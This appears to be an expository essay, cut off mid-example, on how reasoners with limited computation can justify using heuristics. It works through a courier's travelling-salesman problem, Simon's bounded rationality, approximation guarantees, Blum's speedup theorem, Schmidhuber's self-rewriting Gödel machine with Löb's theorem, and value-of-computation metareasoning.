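# Justifying a heuristic without proving it optimal: how reasoners with limited computation choose their methods

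## The question and the terms it needs

A heuristic is a method that skips some of the available information or inference and does not guarantee the best answer. Doctors, chess players, delivery firms and computer programs rely on heuristics, mostly because they lack the time for the alternative. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1950s about when this is reasonable. A proof that a method gives the best answer, or something close to it, would justify using it, but a reasoner who is short of time and computing power often cannot carry out that proof either. It is unclear what should justify the method in that case.

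### A courier with 60 places to visit

A courier has to visit 60 places, including the depot where the trip starts and ends, and has to leave within seconds. The courier knows the distance between each pair of places and wants the shortest round trip. Mathematicians call the task of finding that trip the travelling-salesman problem.

There are too many trips through 60 places to list them all. From the starting place, there are 59 choices for the first stop, 58 for the next, and so on. *Travelling Salesman Problem*, a set of course notes from Dalhousie University, uses this reasoning to derive (n−1)! tours of n places. If a trip is equally long in both directions, half of those tours are duplicates, which leaves 59!/2, or about 7×10⁷⁹.

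An exact procedure is a method that is certain to return the best answer if it runs to the end. Listing everything is one exact procedure, and dynamic programming is a much better one. It rests on the observation that once the courier has covered some set of places and is standing at one of them, the order of the earlier stops no longer matters, only their total length. So for every set S of places and every last stop j in S, the programme stores D(S, j), the length of the shortest path that leaves the depot, covers S and ends at j. It builds large sets out of small ones:

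$$D(S,j)=\min_{i\in S,\ i\neq j}\big[D(S\setminus\{j\},i)+c_{ij}\big]$$

where c_ij is the distance from i to j. Adding the trip home to each of the final entries and taking the smallest total gives the shortest tour. MathWorld's *Held-Karp Algorithm* puts the running time at the order of n²2ⁿ steps and the memory at the order of n2ⁿ entries. For 60 places that is about 4×10²¹ steps, or some 130,000 years at a billion steps a second. (A careful count comes out about eight times lower, which is no help to the courier.)

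The courier could instead always drive to the nearest place not yet visited. This heuristic takes 59 comparisons at the depot, 58 at the next stop, and 1,770 in all, which a phone can do in an instant. But it can produce a longer route than necessary. Suppose three stops lie on a straight road through the depot, at 1 km east, 4.5 km east and 2 km west. A courier following the heuristic drives to the nearer eastern stop, back past the depot to the western stop, then to the far eastern stop and home, 15 km in total. Visiting both eastern stops before the western one takes 13 km.

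Thorstad, in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, describes most heuristics as processing only part of the evidence or drawing only some of the inferences that it supports. The nearest-place rule is of the second kind. Over the whole trip it uses each of the 1,770 distances exactly once, so it ignores none of the evidence, but it doesn't calculate how much distance a short hop now will add later.

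Another option, the publicly available solver Concorde, complicates the example. It is also an exact procedure, but it can rule out many routes together without checking each one. *Solving the Clustered Traveling Salesman Problem via TSP methods* (2020) reports that Concorde solves benchmark problems of up to 1,000 places in reasonable time. The paper also cites measurements by Hoos and Stützle in which the median run time for n randomly scattered points grows roughly as 0.21 × 1.24^√n. By that formula, going from 250 places to 1,000 multiplies the median time by about 30, while n²2ⁿ grows by a factor of about 10²²⁷.

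So a specialised solver will usually finish 60 places quickly, and the courier may well have the shortest route before leaving, but this isn't guaranteed. *Lower Bounds on the Integrality Ratio of the Subtour LP* (2021) describes specially constructed layouts that Concorde solves very slowly. Concorde solved one layout of 36 points in under a second, but needed more than 1,000 seconds after a small change in how the points were spread over three lines. At 52 points, some layouts took over two days, while an older family of test layouts of the same size took about 10 seconds. A real delivery round is unlikely to look like any of these. It is also unlikely to look like randomly scattered points, because addresses bunch together in streets and towns. The 2020 clustering paper reports no known earlier study of how Concorde behaves on sharply clustered problems.

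### Rationality for limited reasoners

A bounded reasoner is a person or machine whose time, memory and computing steps are limited enough to affect which methods it can use. The phrase comes from "bounded rationality", a term the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s. He was criticising the "economic man" of theory, who knows every choice available, foresees every consequence and can solve any optimisation problem needed to find the best option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted to replace this figure with a kind of rational behaviour that organisms could manage with the information and computing capacity they actually have.

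Two decades later Simon (1976), in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, argued that economists and psychologists had been using the word "rational" for different things. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the actor's goals under the given constraints, however the actor arrived at it. For example, if prices and nutritional requirements fix the cheapest adequate diet, anyone who eats that diet is substantively rational. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so one judges the method. In the travelling salesman problem, one of Simon's examples, a shortest route exists, but he saw no point in prescribing it to someone who cannot find it with an acceptable amount of computing. He concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions.

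He also thought computing the optimum was infeasible for travelling-salesman problems "of any size and complexity", on computers "present and prospective". The Concorde solver makes that look too pessimistic. The distinction still holds, since dynamic programming is still useless at 60 places and there is still no guarantee of how long Concorde will take. But what a bounded reasoner can't compute evidently depends on which methods people have invented so far, as well as on the size of the problem.

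When a reasoner cannot find the best option, it can satisfice, which means taking the first option it finds that meets a preset standard. The courier might set a limit of 90 km and take the first route found that is shorter. In the chess research that Simon summarises, expert players seldom considered as many as 100 branches before a move, and they stopped searching once they found a move that was good enough for the position.

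Simon sometimes used "satisficing" broadly, to include simplifying a problem until the simple version can be solved exactly. He and his colleagues had done this for factory production, where they treated costs as a quadratic function. They knew this was not quite accurate, but it made the calculations easier and the errors seemed tolerable. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, use the narrower meaning, in which the reasoner deliberates until a solution reaches a preset "aspiration level". The narrower meaning is more useful, because almost every practical calculation would count as satisficing under the broad one.

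The British statistician I. J. Good drew a related distinction in 1971. Type I rationality means choosing whatever has the highest expected utility (the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability), ignoring the time and effort of thinking. Type II rationality, in Good's words as quoted by Russell and Subramanian, is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, illustrates the difference with an agent who can either calculate the right choice or flip a coin. Flipping the coin is silly if calculating takes no time or effort, but it is the better method if the calculation will overrun the deadline and a late answer is worth as little as a wrong one. The coin at least has a chance of being right.

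In the 1960s, the decision theorist Leonard Savage noticed a problem with his own theory of probability. Someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

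Doyle treats type II rationality and procedural rationality as the same idea, which seems a little hasty. Simon agreed that one can include the resources used by computation in the problem and call the result optimising, but he thought this missed the important change, from describing the best solution to devising workable procedures. (He was not entirely consistent, since Russell and Subramanian also quote him describing the overall problem as finding the best decision after accounting for the resources computation uses.) The difference matters for the courier. A type II courier must still find a maximum, now over ways of thinking as well as routes, and this may be harder than finding the shortest route. A procedurally rational courier needs only an appropriate method, which is easier to find, but this standard depends heavily on what counts as appropriate.

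There is also some disagreement about whether the idealised and bounded standards compete. Thorstad distinguishes a weak view, on which they are compatible ways of assessing the same reasoner, from a strong view, on which there is only one kind of rationality and it takes the reasoner's limits into account. He leans towards the strong view. On either view, the shortest route is still the standard for grading other routes, even if nobody would advise the courier to compute it.

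### Three claims about a heuristic

Suppose the courier follows the nearest-place rule, gets a route of 84 km and sets off. Someone who wants to defend this could be defending any of the following:

- **This answer is optimal.** No other available answer is better, leaving aside what it cost to find. Here that means no round trip through the 60 places is shorter than 84 km.
- **This method is optimal.** No other method does better, by some stated measure, over the range of problems in question.
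- **This method is worth using here.** Given this deadline, this machine and the other methods to hand, the courier does well to use it.

People often confuse these. The nearest-place rule may happen to produce the shortest route on some mornings, but that is weak evidence that the rule is good. Doyle makes the same point with the stopped clock that is right twice a day. A method can also be optimal and still not be worth using. If route length is the only measure, no method beats dynamic programming, but it takes too long for the courier to use. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. If the measure includes time, a different method may be optimal, so a claim that a method is optimal means little without a stated measure.

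The claim that a method is worth using is weaker than the other two, but a method's speed alone doesn't establish it. Simon describes experiments in which people saw a random sequence made up of 70% one symbol and 30% another, and had to guess what came next. Always guessing the more common symbol is right 70% of the time, but almost nobody did that. People looked for patterns and ended up guessing each symbol about as often as it appeared, which is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Their method was less accurate and took more work, so limited computing power doesn't justify it. Similarly, a courier with Concorde installed on a phone has less reason to settle for the nearest-place rule than a courier with only a paper map.

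Thorstad argues that a method's performance on a single occasion is largely luck, and that the best-known heuristics all do well in some environments and badly in others. So "here" has to mean something like "on delivery rounds of this sort", though it is not obvious how broad that sort should be.

### Proof, evidence and being able to show it

A proof derives a claim from premises in such a way that the claim must be true if the premises are. Evidence only makes a claim more likely. If Concorde runs to the end and has no bugs, the courier has a proof that no route is shorter than the one it returns. If the courier tries a thousand small changes to the 84 km route and none of them shortens it, the courier has evidence, possibly quite good, that the route is the shortest, but a shorter one may still exist. Proving that none does can be much harder than finding a good route.

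The belief that Concorde is fast at this size comes from timing it on benchmarks and random points and fitting a curve to the results. The two-day runs at 52 points show how badly such evidence can mislead when applied to problems unlike those tested.

A courier can rarely prove outright that a method is worth using, because the claim depends on facts about the world, such as the consequences of a late start and where tomorrow's addresses will be. At most, the courier can prove it from assumptions and then look for evidence that they hold. Simon makes the same point about his factory method, whose quadratic cost function had to be justified anew in every application. People often skip that step. In 1992, Doyle complained that most heuristic methods were in use "without any real information about their probability of usefulness", and asked whether anyone could show that the hopes placed in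 them were reasonable.

Being justified in using a method is also different from being able to show that one is. If justification required that ability, most skilled judgement would be unjustified. A courier with twenty years on the same streets may choose routes well because of that experience, yet be unable to tell a sceptic anything except that the choices work. Simon thought that experienced chess masters and business executives are in much the same position, since they recognise familiar patterns and react without much awareness of how they do it. Thorstad adds that people often cannot tell which heuristic they are using, and that finding out may take a detailed laboratory study.

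Justification seems to need more than a good result, though perhaps less than an argument the reasoner can state. Doyle calls a choice explicitly rational if the agent reached it by calculating and comparing the alternatives, and implicitly rational if it is in fact the best by the agent's preferences, however the agent came to it. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion can be implicitly rational, which seems fair. But so can someone whose fixed rule happens to fit the occasion, and few people would call that person justified.

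The question is what justifies a bounded reasoner in thinking that a heuristic is worth using in a given case, when it can't prove that either the answer or the method is optimal. This includes whether the reasoner must be able to show its grounds or only needs to have them. A reasoner with such grounds might still be obliged to use as few heuristics as it can, but that claim needs a separate argument.

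## What it costs to prove a method optimal

Some proofs about the courier's problem take much more work than others. A proof about a single route can take little work. A proof about every route a method will ever return takes more, but mathematicians can do it once and couriers can reuse the result. A proof that no other method is better is the most ambitious kind, and for some problems no such proof can exist.

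### Proving something about one route

Suppose the courier has a route of 102 km and a proof that no round trip through the 60 places is shorter than 100 km. The courier's route is then at most 2% longer than the shortest one, whether it came from a lucky guess or an hour of computing. The lower bound of 100 km is a certificate, meaning something checkable that proves a claim about one answer.

Lower bounds usually come from solving an easier problem. Deleting one leg from a round trip leaves a spanning tree, a network that joins all the places without loops. So the shortest round trip is at least as long as the shortest spanning tree, which a phone can find in an instant. But the tree can be much shorter than the trip. In the earlier example of three stops on a straight road, the shortest spanning tree is the 6.5 km of road between the outermost stops, while the shortest trip is 13 km.

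The Held–Karp relaxation gives a better bound. Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan (2020), in *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP*, write it as follows, where c(u,v) is the distance between places u and v:

$$\min \sum_{u,v} c(u,v)\,x_{uv}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{u}x_{uv}=2 \text{ for each } v,\quad \sum_{u\in S,\,v\notin S}x_{uv}\ge 2 \text{ for each } S,\quad x_{uv}\ge 0$$

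For a real route, x_uv is 1 if the route uses the leg between u and v, and 0 otherwise. The route uses two legs at every place, and it has to enter and leave every group S that contains some but not all of the places. The relaxation keeps these requirements but also allows x_uv to be a fraction, which makes the problem much easier to solve. Since every real route meets the requirements, the relaxation's minimum can't be longer than the shortest real route.

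This works perfectly on the straight road. Every point between the outermost stops has stops on both sides, so a round trip must cross it at least twice. The outermost stops are 6.5 km apart, so no trip can be shorter than 13 km. The courier has therefore proved that the 13 km trip is the shortest without checking any other order.

In harder cases the bound is lower than the length of the shortest route, because a solution with fractions need not correspond to any route. If the best bound is 80 km and the courier's route is 102 km, the courier knows only that the route is at most 27.5% longer than the shortest one. The gap may be due to a bad route or a weak bound, and finding out which can take most of the computing time. The layouts on which the Concorde solver ran for two days come from a paper about how far below the shortest route's length this relaxation's bound can be.

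### Guarantees for a whole method

A certificate arrives only after the route does. A courier who wants to know beforehand how bad a method's routes can be needs a worst-case guarantee. Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found the best-known one in the 1970s. It assumes that distances are the same in both directions (so no one-way streets) and that going straight from one place to another is never longer than going through a third. Their method has three steps:

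1. Join all the places with the shortest spanning tree.
2. Find the places where an odd number of the tree's legs meet. There is always an even number of such places. Pair them off so that the total distance within the pairs is as small as possible, and add those legs.
3. Every place now has an even number of legs, so some closed walk uses each leg exactly once. Follow it, skipping any place already visited.

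Let L be the length of the shortest route. The tree is no longer than L, as before. To bound the pairing, suppose a driver follows the shortest route but stops only at the odd places, which divides the trip into legs. Taking every other leg gives one pairing of the odd places, and the remaining legs give another. Together the two pairings are no longer than L, so the shorter one is at most L/2, and the best pairing is no longer than that. The total is therefore at most 3L/2, and skipping places already visited cannot add to it.

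The courier needs no extra computation for this proof, since it holds for every round that meets the assumptions. Each run also gives a bound on how much longer its route is than the shortest one. If the tree is 68 km long and the pairing 18 km, the route is at most 86 km and the shortest route is at least 68 km, so the courier's route is less than 27% longer than the shortest.

A better analysis of the same method could not lower the 3/2 bound, as an example with 100 places in a row shows. Neighbours are 1 km apart, and places two steps apart are only 1.001 km from each other. The shortest tree is the row itself, which is 99 km long, and only its two ends have an odd number of connections. Joining them adds about 50 km, so the method's trip is about 149 km long. A trip that goes out along every other place and returns along the rest is only about 100 km.

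A method with a better guarantee for distances in general took more than forty years to find. Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan's method, published at a conference in 2021, starts from a random tree based on the Held–Karp solution instead of the shortest tree. They proved that the average length of its routes is at most 3/2 − ε times the shortest, for some ε greater than 10⁻³⁶. When the shortest route is 100 km, the guaranteed improvement is 10⁻³¹ metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus. The proof is more than 80 pages long. *Dual Charging for Half-Integral TSP* (2025) cites a 2023 version of the result that needs no random choices.

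The method probably performs much better than its proved guarantee. Karlin and colleagues know of no example in which its average route is more than 4/3 as long as the shortest. The 10⁻³⁶ reflects how hard the method is to analyse, so a courier who ranked methods by their proved guarantees would be ranking them partly by how well mathematicians understand them.

Even a nearly shortest route can be hard to guarantee. Karlin and colleagues report that finding a route at most 123/122 times as long as the shortest, or about 0.8% longer, is NP-hard under the same assumptions about distance, so a fast method for doing it would yield fast methods for a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one. If a detour can be shorter than the direct way, even very loose guarantees are NP-hard. But for points on a flat plane with straight-line distances, fast methods exist for any fixed tolerance,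 such as 1%. The guarantee available for the courier's round therefore depends on which class of problems it belongs to.

### Proving that no method is faster

We can sometimes prove that no method is substantially faster than a given one. Van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, gives the example of sorting n numbers in about n log n steps. To make this precise, let Φ_i(x) be the time that program i takes on input x. A program j is optimal up to an overhead R if every program i that computes the same function satisfies Φ_j(x) ≤ R(Φ_i(x)) for all but finitely many inputs x. The definition has to allow some overhead because a programmer can speed up any program on a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, by a constant factor.

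In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some functions have no optimal program, however generous the overhead. For any computable R that grows faster than its input, there is a function f such that every program i for f has a rival j, also for f, with

$$R(\Phi_j(x))<\Phi_i(x)\quad\text{for all but finitely many } x.$$

*Favorite Theorems* (2005), a post on a blog about complexity theory, describes a function that has no fastest program. For any program that computes it in t(n) steps, another takes only log t(n) steps, a third takes log log t(n), and so on without end.

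The number of steps can't go on shrinking forever on any one input. Each improvement holds only from some point onwards, and that point moves further out as the programs get faster. The proof builds f by going through a list of all programs and making f differ from the output of any program that is too quick too often. It has to do this at most once for each program, so the work for the first thousand programs, say, is finite, and a faster program for f can look up the results in a table. But nobody can tell in advance which of the thousand f will have to differ from, so nobody knows how long the table has to be. Blum later proved that no procedure can take an arbitrary program for f and return a faster one.

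Van Emde Boas mentions a common doubt that the theorem matters in practice, since a program that becomes faster only on inputs beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is worthless. He also thought it highly unlikely that these artificial functions would encode any interesting mathematical theory. Blum also found problems that nobody can speed up by much. So the theorem rules out a general policy of always using the optimal program, but it doesn't show that any particular everyday problem lacks one.

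Leonid Levin's universal search is, in a loose sense, an optimal method for finding a route under 90 km, if there is one. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives the shorter programs more time, and tests whatever they produce. Each test is quick, since it only adds up 60 distances, and the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest program for the job. According to Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, that constant is typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Marcus Hutter designed a search that reduces the factor to barely more than 1, but it also needs a fixed amount of extra time, which may be enormous. These delays make either search a bad choice for the courier, even though it is proven optimal in this sense.

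### A mailman with an eight-hour day

In *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, which dates from the late 1980s, Hansson and Mayer (2013) argued that nobody should expect guarantees of optimality. They criticised researchers who designed search algorithms to guarantee the shortest path. In their view, the quality of an answer depends on everything the user cares about, including the time spent finding it. They describe a general who has to choose between two colonels. One would produce a brilliant and safe battle plan in three days, the other a somewhat risky plan in under three hours. If both plans were finished, the general would take the safer one. But the general has to choose a colonel before either plan exists, and if time is short, may have to choose the quicker one.

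Hansson and Mayer first argue that a reasoner with limited resources can't always guarantee an answer that is best overall, meaning that no other answer is better once the effort of finding it is also counted. Their example is a robot mailman that has eight hours a day to plan and deliver packages in an office building. To guarantee that its plan is best, the robot has to find the plan and verify that no other is better. The time needed for verification grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so in a large enough building the robot doesn't have time to verify its plan and can't guarantee that it is best.

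A computer that runs at a billion steps a second can do about 2.9 × 10¹³ steps in eight hours. Dynamic programming takes n²2ⁿ steps for n places, so in that time it can handle 34 places, ignoring memory limits. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only 43. If dynamic programming were the only exact procedure, the robot would run out of time in a fairly ordinary office building, and faster hardware would hardly help.

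However, a better method such as Concorde does help. Exponential time is a worst case, and Hansson and Mayer say only that the usual ways of discarding many paths at once *typically* fail to avoid it. That was fair of the algorithms they knew, but nobody has proved that every possible algorithm must take exponential time on such problems. If their premise about exponential time is right, their conclusion holds for "sufficiently large" buildings, but a robot in a particular building can't infer that proving today's plan optimal is infeasible. In an enormous building, the robot couldn't walk the round in eight hours even with the best plan, whether or not it could prove that plan optimal. The robot might also settle for proving that its plan is within 2% of the best, which often takes much less time than closing the remaining gap.

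### Spoiling an answer by checking it

Hansson and Mayer's other argument is stranger. It concerns an ideal agent with unlimited resources, who nevertheless prefers to use less of them when other things are equal. They measure computing time by the number of positions the agent generates, which means working out where a step from a known position leads. Suppose the best path runs through ten positions:

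1. An algorithm claims to guarantee the answer that is best overall.
2. It has to generate at least the ten positions on the best path, or it couldn't report that path.
3. It can't generate an eleventh. If it did, the same path found by generating only ten would be better overall, and the algorithm's answer wouldn't be the best.
4. So it generates exactly ten positions and never looks at a turning off the path.
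5. One of those turnings might lead to a shorter path, so the algorithm has no grounds for its guarantee.

They conclude that verifying an answer makes it worse, and that an agent could guarantee its answer was the best only if it already knew that it was.

The argument depends on step 3, which counts computing time against the answer. If only length matters, there is no paradox. Hansson and Mayer dismiss an agent who is indifferent to computing time, because such an agent would be satisfied with an algorithm that never finishes. But someone can be indifferent between waiting one hour and waiting two and still want an answer. For example, a courier who leaves at nine o'clock whatever happens might reasonably not care how long the computing takes, as long as it finishes by nine.

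Step 3 also compares the algorithm with one that goes straight to the best path and looks at nothing else, which is an odd standard because it makes all thinking count as waste. Such an algorithm exists for any single problem, since a program could just print the right answer, but nobody can pick it out without already knowing the answer. If the courier judges methods by how they do over many mornings, a method that checks its routes may be the best available, because the program that prints Monday's best route is useless on Tuesday. Russell and Subramanian have proved results of roughly this kind about programs for particular machines.

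The loss may also be trivial. If a check takes one second and the courier values a second as much as 10 metres of driving, checking makes the answer 10 metres worse than the same route unchecked. The paradox still holds, but a loss this small is no reason to skip the check. Some checks also don't involve trying out alternatives. Hansson and Mayer assume that an algorithm can learn the effect of a step only by taking it, but the courier on the straight road can prove the 13 km trip shortest from a general fact about round trips. The proof takes some time, so the answer is still not quite the best overall, though it is very close.

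A reasoner that counts its own computation against the value of its answer can't demand proof that the answer is optimal once that computation is included. Hansson and Mayer recommend choosing the method with the highest expected utility instead. They tested this on the Eight Puzzle, a three-by-three board of sliding tiles, using an algorithm that looks a fixed number of moves ahead before each move. Their system estimated the solution length, memory and time for each depth of lookahead, and chose the depth with the highest expected utility. It picked the depth that turned out best in 88.3% of cases, and its worst choices reduced utility by less than 0.1%. The puzzle is tiny and the user was hypothetical, but the system chose well without proving anything about its choices, and the evidence for it is its record in these trials.

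### A machine that acts only on proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design named after the logician Kurt Gödel, takes the opposite approach. It is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may be quite poor, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The machine's goal is to maximise a utility function, typically the expected sum of its future rewards:

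$$u(s,Env)=E_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s,Env\Big]$$

Here s is the state of the machine, Env the state of its environment, t the present time, T the end of the machine's life and r(τ) the reward at time τ. The expectation E_μ depends on the probabilities of the environment's possible reactions. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, which is close to the courier's problem, the machine receives a map and has until time T to find a round trip. Its only reward is 1 divided by the length of the shortest trip it has found by then.

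The proof searcher works from axioms that the designer supplies. They state:

- how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- what instructions and actions cost, and which inputs count as rewards
- how the environment may react
- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability
- the machine's own starting code
- the utility function

Including its own code isn't circular, since programmers can write programs that print themselves in full.

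To find proofs, the machine runs "proof techniques", which are programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a valid rule to earlier lines or recording what is currently in memory, so they can't add an invalid step. Each technique w has a starting probability P(w), which is higher for shorter programs. In phase i (i = 1, 2, 3, ...), the machine runs every technique with P(w) of at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps. A technique that needs a million steps and has a probability of one in a billion will finish after roughly 10¹⁵ steps in total. At a billion steps a second, that is about twelve days.

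The machine rewrites itself when it has found a candidate program and proved a statement of this form:

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)\big]>u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that transfers control to the candidate when set to 1. Before switching, the machine has to prove that switching at time t₁ has a higher expected utility than continuing as it is. If it completes the proof before t₁, it switches.

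Schmidhuber's main theorem is that any such rewrite is "globally optimal", provided the utility function can be written formally and the axioms are consistent. The proof is that carrying on as before means continuing to search, so its value already includes the benefit of every rewrite the machine would find later. If switching now is better than carrying on, it is therefore also better than waiting for another rewrite.

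This guarantee is weaker than "globally optimal" suggests. It compares a rewrite only with what the present searcher would go on to achieve, and some other program for the same hardware might do far better than either. If the present searcher would find nothing more for as long as the machine runs, even a tiny improvement qualifies. The guarantee also requires only that the axioms be consistent, and consistent axioms can be false. If they describe the addresses as scattered at random when they cluster along a few streets, the machine may prove that a rewrite is useful and then perform worse after adopting it.

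Some useful proofs should still be easy, because the machine needs to prove only which option is better, not how much either is worth. For example, doubling the speed of part of its searcher with negligible overhead is clearly worthwhile when most of its running time remains. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine with an empty fridge half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to plan the perfect route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying hungry.

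### Where the machine stalls

Some useful rewrites have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and can be listed by a program leaves some true statements unprovable. A statement about the benefit of a rewrite could be one of them. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine has to ignore such rewrites, and says that humans can't do much about them either. His claim about humans isn't convincing, because people adopt unproved improvements all the time. One of his own earlier systems did too. It kept a change to itself if measured rewards then came in faster over the long run, and otherwise undid it. He considers that approach much weaker in theory, but it solved a complex task in practice. The later Darwin Gödel Machine also replaced proof with tests.

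The difficulty of proof is probably the bigger obstacle. Suppose a Gödel machine has thirty seconds to plan the courier's round and starts with the nearest-place rule. Switching to Concorde would very likely help, but a proof of this needs some premise about how long Concorde will take on these 60 places, and nobody has proved a useful limit. The designer could add an axiom that Concorde has a 99% probability of finishing within ten seconds. That would make the proof easy, but no more reliable than the timing tests behind the axiom.

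Adding an axiom to a theory can give some of its existing theorems much shorter proofs. Van Emde Boas describes a 1936 remark of Gödel's that this happens when the theory could neither prove nor disprove the new axiom. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which useful theorems a designer should build in so that the machine needn't prove them from scratch. A designer can safely add a theorem that someone has already proved, but adding an unproved statement means trusting it on other grounds, which the design was meant to avoid.

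The machine may also have trouble trusting proofs as such. A logical system is sound if everything it proves is true. One would like a system to be able to prove, for each statement A, that if it can prove A then A is true. Löb's theorem, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) writes with □ for "is provable", rules this out for consistent systems that include basic arithmetic:

$$\Box(\Box A\Rightarrow A)\Rightarrow\Box A$$

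If the system can prove "if A is provable, then A", it can already prove A. So it can prove that a proof of A would be reliable only when it can prove A itself, which makes the assurance unnecessary.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, shows what this means for a machine that may act only on proof, using cases mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Suppose the courier's phone may recommend a route only after proving that it is within 2% of the shortest. The phone passes the work to a server that uses the same axioms, and the server reports that it has found a proof. The phone can conclude that a proof exists, but not that the route is within 2%, because it can't prove its own axioms sound. It has to fetch the proof and check every line. Checking a short certificate is easy, but some statements have proofs too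 long for any computer to write out, even though it is easy to prove that those proofs exist.

Weaver shows that letting the phone act on "A is provable" as well as on A doesn't solve the problem in every case. A machine might prove that each of the statements A(1), A(2), A(3) and so on is provable, and still be unable to prove that A(n) holds for every n. He suggests letting machines act on a weaker property, "assertibility", which roughly means having a rational warrant. His extended system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, but it can't infer A from "A is assertible". His proof that the system never counts a false statement of arithmetic as assertible also assumes that the original axioms are true, which the designer still has to trust without proof.

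It isn't obvious how much of this carries over to the Gödel machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) classes it as a utility maximiser that requires proof where others would calculate, and contrasts it with the agents that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied. The difficulty seems most likely to arise when the machine tries to replace its own proof searcher. It would then have to show that the new searcher will make only good changes. The natural argument is that the new searcher will prove each change useful first, but that assumes the proofs are sound, which the machine can't establish in general. Schmidhuber writes that a proof that a rewrite is useful automatically covers all later rewrites it leads to. That is true, but it doesn't show that the machine can find such a proof. A rewrite that runs the same search faster may avoid the problem.

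### If justified use required proof

If using a method were justified only once the reasoner had proved it optimal, a courier with a few seconds to spare could not justifiably use the nearest-place rule, Christofides' method or Concorde. The courier could not justifiably look for a proof either, because that is also a method nobody has proved optimal. Even the Gödel machine would fail this test, because it runs its first problem solver and first proof searcher before it has proved anything. The solver is usually poor, and the searcher is optimal only up to a constant factor.

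A milder rule would require proof only for changes, as the Gödel machine does. This makes sense if the present method is tolerable and a bad change would be disastrous or impossible to undo. But it favours whichever method came first. Suppose one courier has always used the nearest-place rule and another has always used Concorde. Without a proof, each would have to keep their current method, even if they both had the same evidence.

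It is more reasonable to treat proof as one good reason among others for choosing a method, and to use it where it takes little work. Proving that a single answer is within a stated margin of the optimum is often easy. A courier with a 102 km route and a lower bound of 100 km on any route knows that more searching can save at most 2 km. But the bound doesn't show whether saving up to 2 km is worth another minute at the depot.

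## Weighing further thinking against its cost

Suppose a kilometre of driving costs the courier £0.40. (All prices in the courier example are invented.) With a 102 km route and a lower bound of 100 km, more searching can save at most £0.80. If another minute at the depot costs £1.00, the courier should leave now, because the minute would cost more than any shorter route could save. If the minute costs £0.50, the bound isn't enough to decide, and the courier has to estimate how much shorter the route is likely to get.

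Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop. Eric Horvitz developed a theory of it in the late 1980s, as did Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. They treated thinking as an action with benefits and drawbacks, which a reasoner can choose by its expected utility, much as it would choose a route. This is one way to apply Good's type II rationality.

### The value of a computation

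The value of a computation c is the expected value of the best action after the computation, minus the value of the best action now, minus the cost:

$$VOC(c)=E\big[U(\alpha_c)\big]-U(\alpha)-C(c)$$

Here α is the action that looks best now, and U(α) is the expected utility of taking it immediately. α_c is the action that will look best after the computation. The reasoner doesn't yet know which action that will be, so E averages over the computation's possible results, weighted by how likely each seems now. C(c) is the cost of the computation, including any delay. The computation is worth doing if its value is positive.

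A computation that cannot change the action is therefore worth nothing. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes a robot that can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. Finding gold is worth 5, silver 3, copper 2 and nothing 0, while not digging is worth 1. The first site has a 1/8 chance of gold, the second a 1/2 chance of silver, and the third a 1/2 chance of copper. Without testing any site first, the robot should dig for silver, which is worth 1.5 on average.

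A perfectly reliable test for silver raises the robot's average payoff to 2, since the robot gets 3 half the time and otherwise falls back on an option worth 1. The test is worth 0.5 before subtracting its cost. If the test finds silver, testing for copper becomes worthless, because the robot would dig for the silver whatever the result. A fairly reliable test for gold is still worth about 0.06, because a positive result would make the gold site worth 3.33 on average, more than the silver's 3.

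The same reasoning can favour a heuristic over an exact procedure. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, first presented in 1987, Horvitz (2013) pointed out that delay can reduce the value of a full analysis so much that a heuristic has a higher expected value "in spite of assured suboptimality". He divided the value of a method into an object-related part, the worth of the answer, and an inference-related part, which covers delay and other drawbacks of the reasoning itself, such as a doctor's difficulty in following the program's explanation. He also allowed for the two parts to interact, in which case the drawbacks can't simply be subtracted from the worth of the answer. If the courier starts late, for example, rush-hour traffic might make every remaining kilometre slower.

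### Another minute at the depot

Suppose the courier has an 84 km route, which costs £33.60 to drive, and a minute of waiting costs £0.50. The courier expects the phone to shorten the route by 3 km on average if it computes for another minute, which would save £1.20. The net value of that minute is £1.20 − £0.50 = £0.70, so the courier lets the phone continue.

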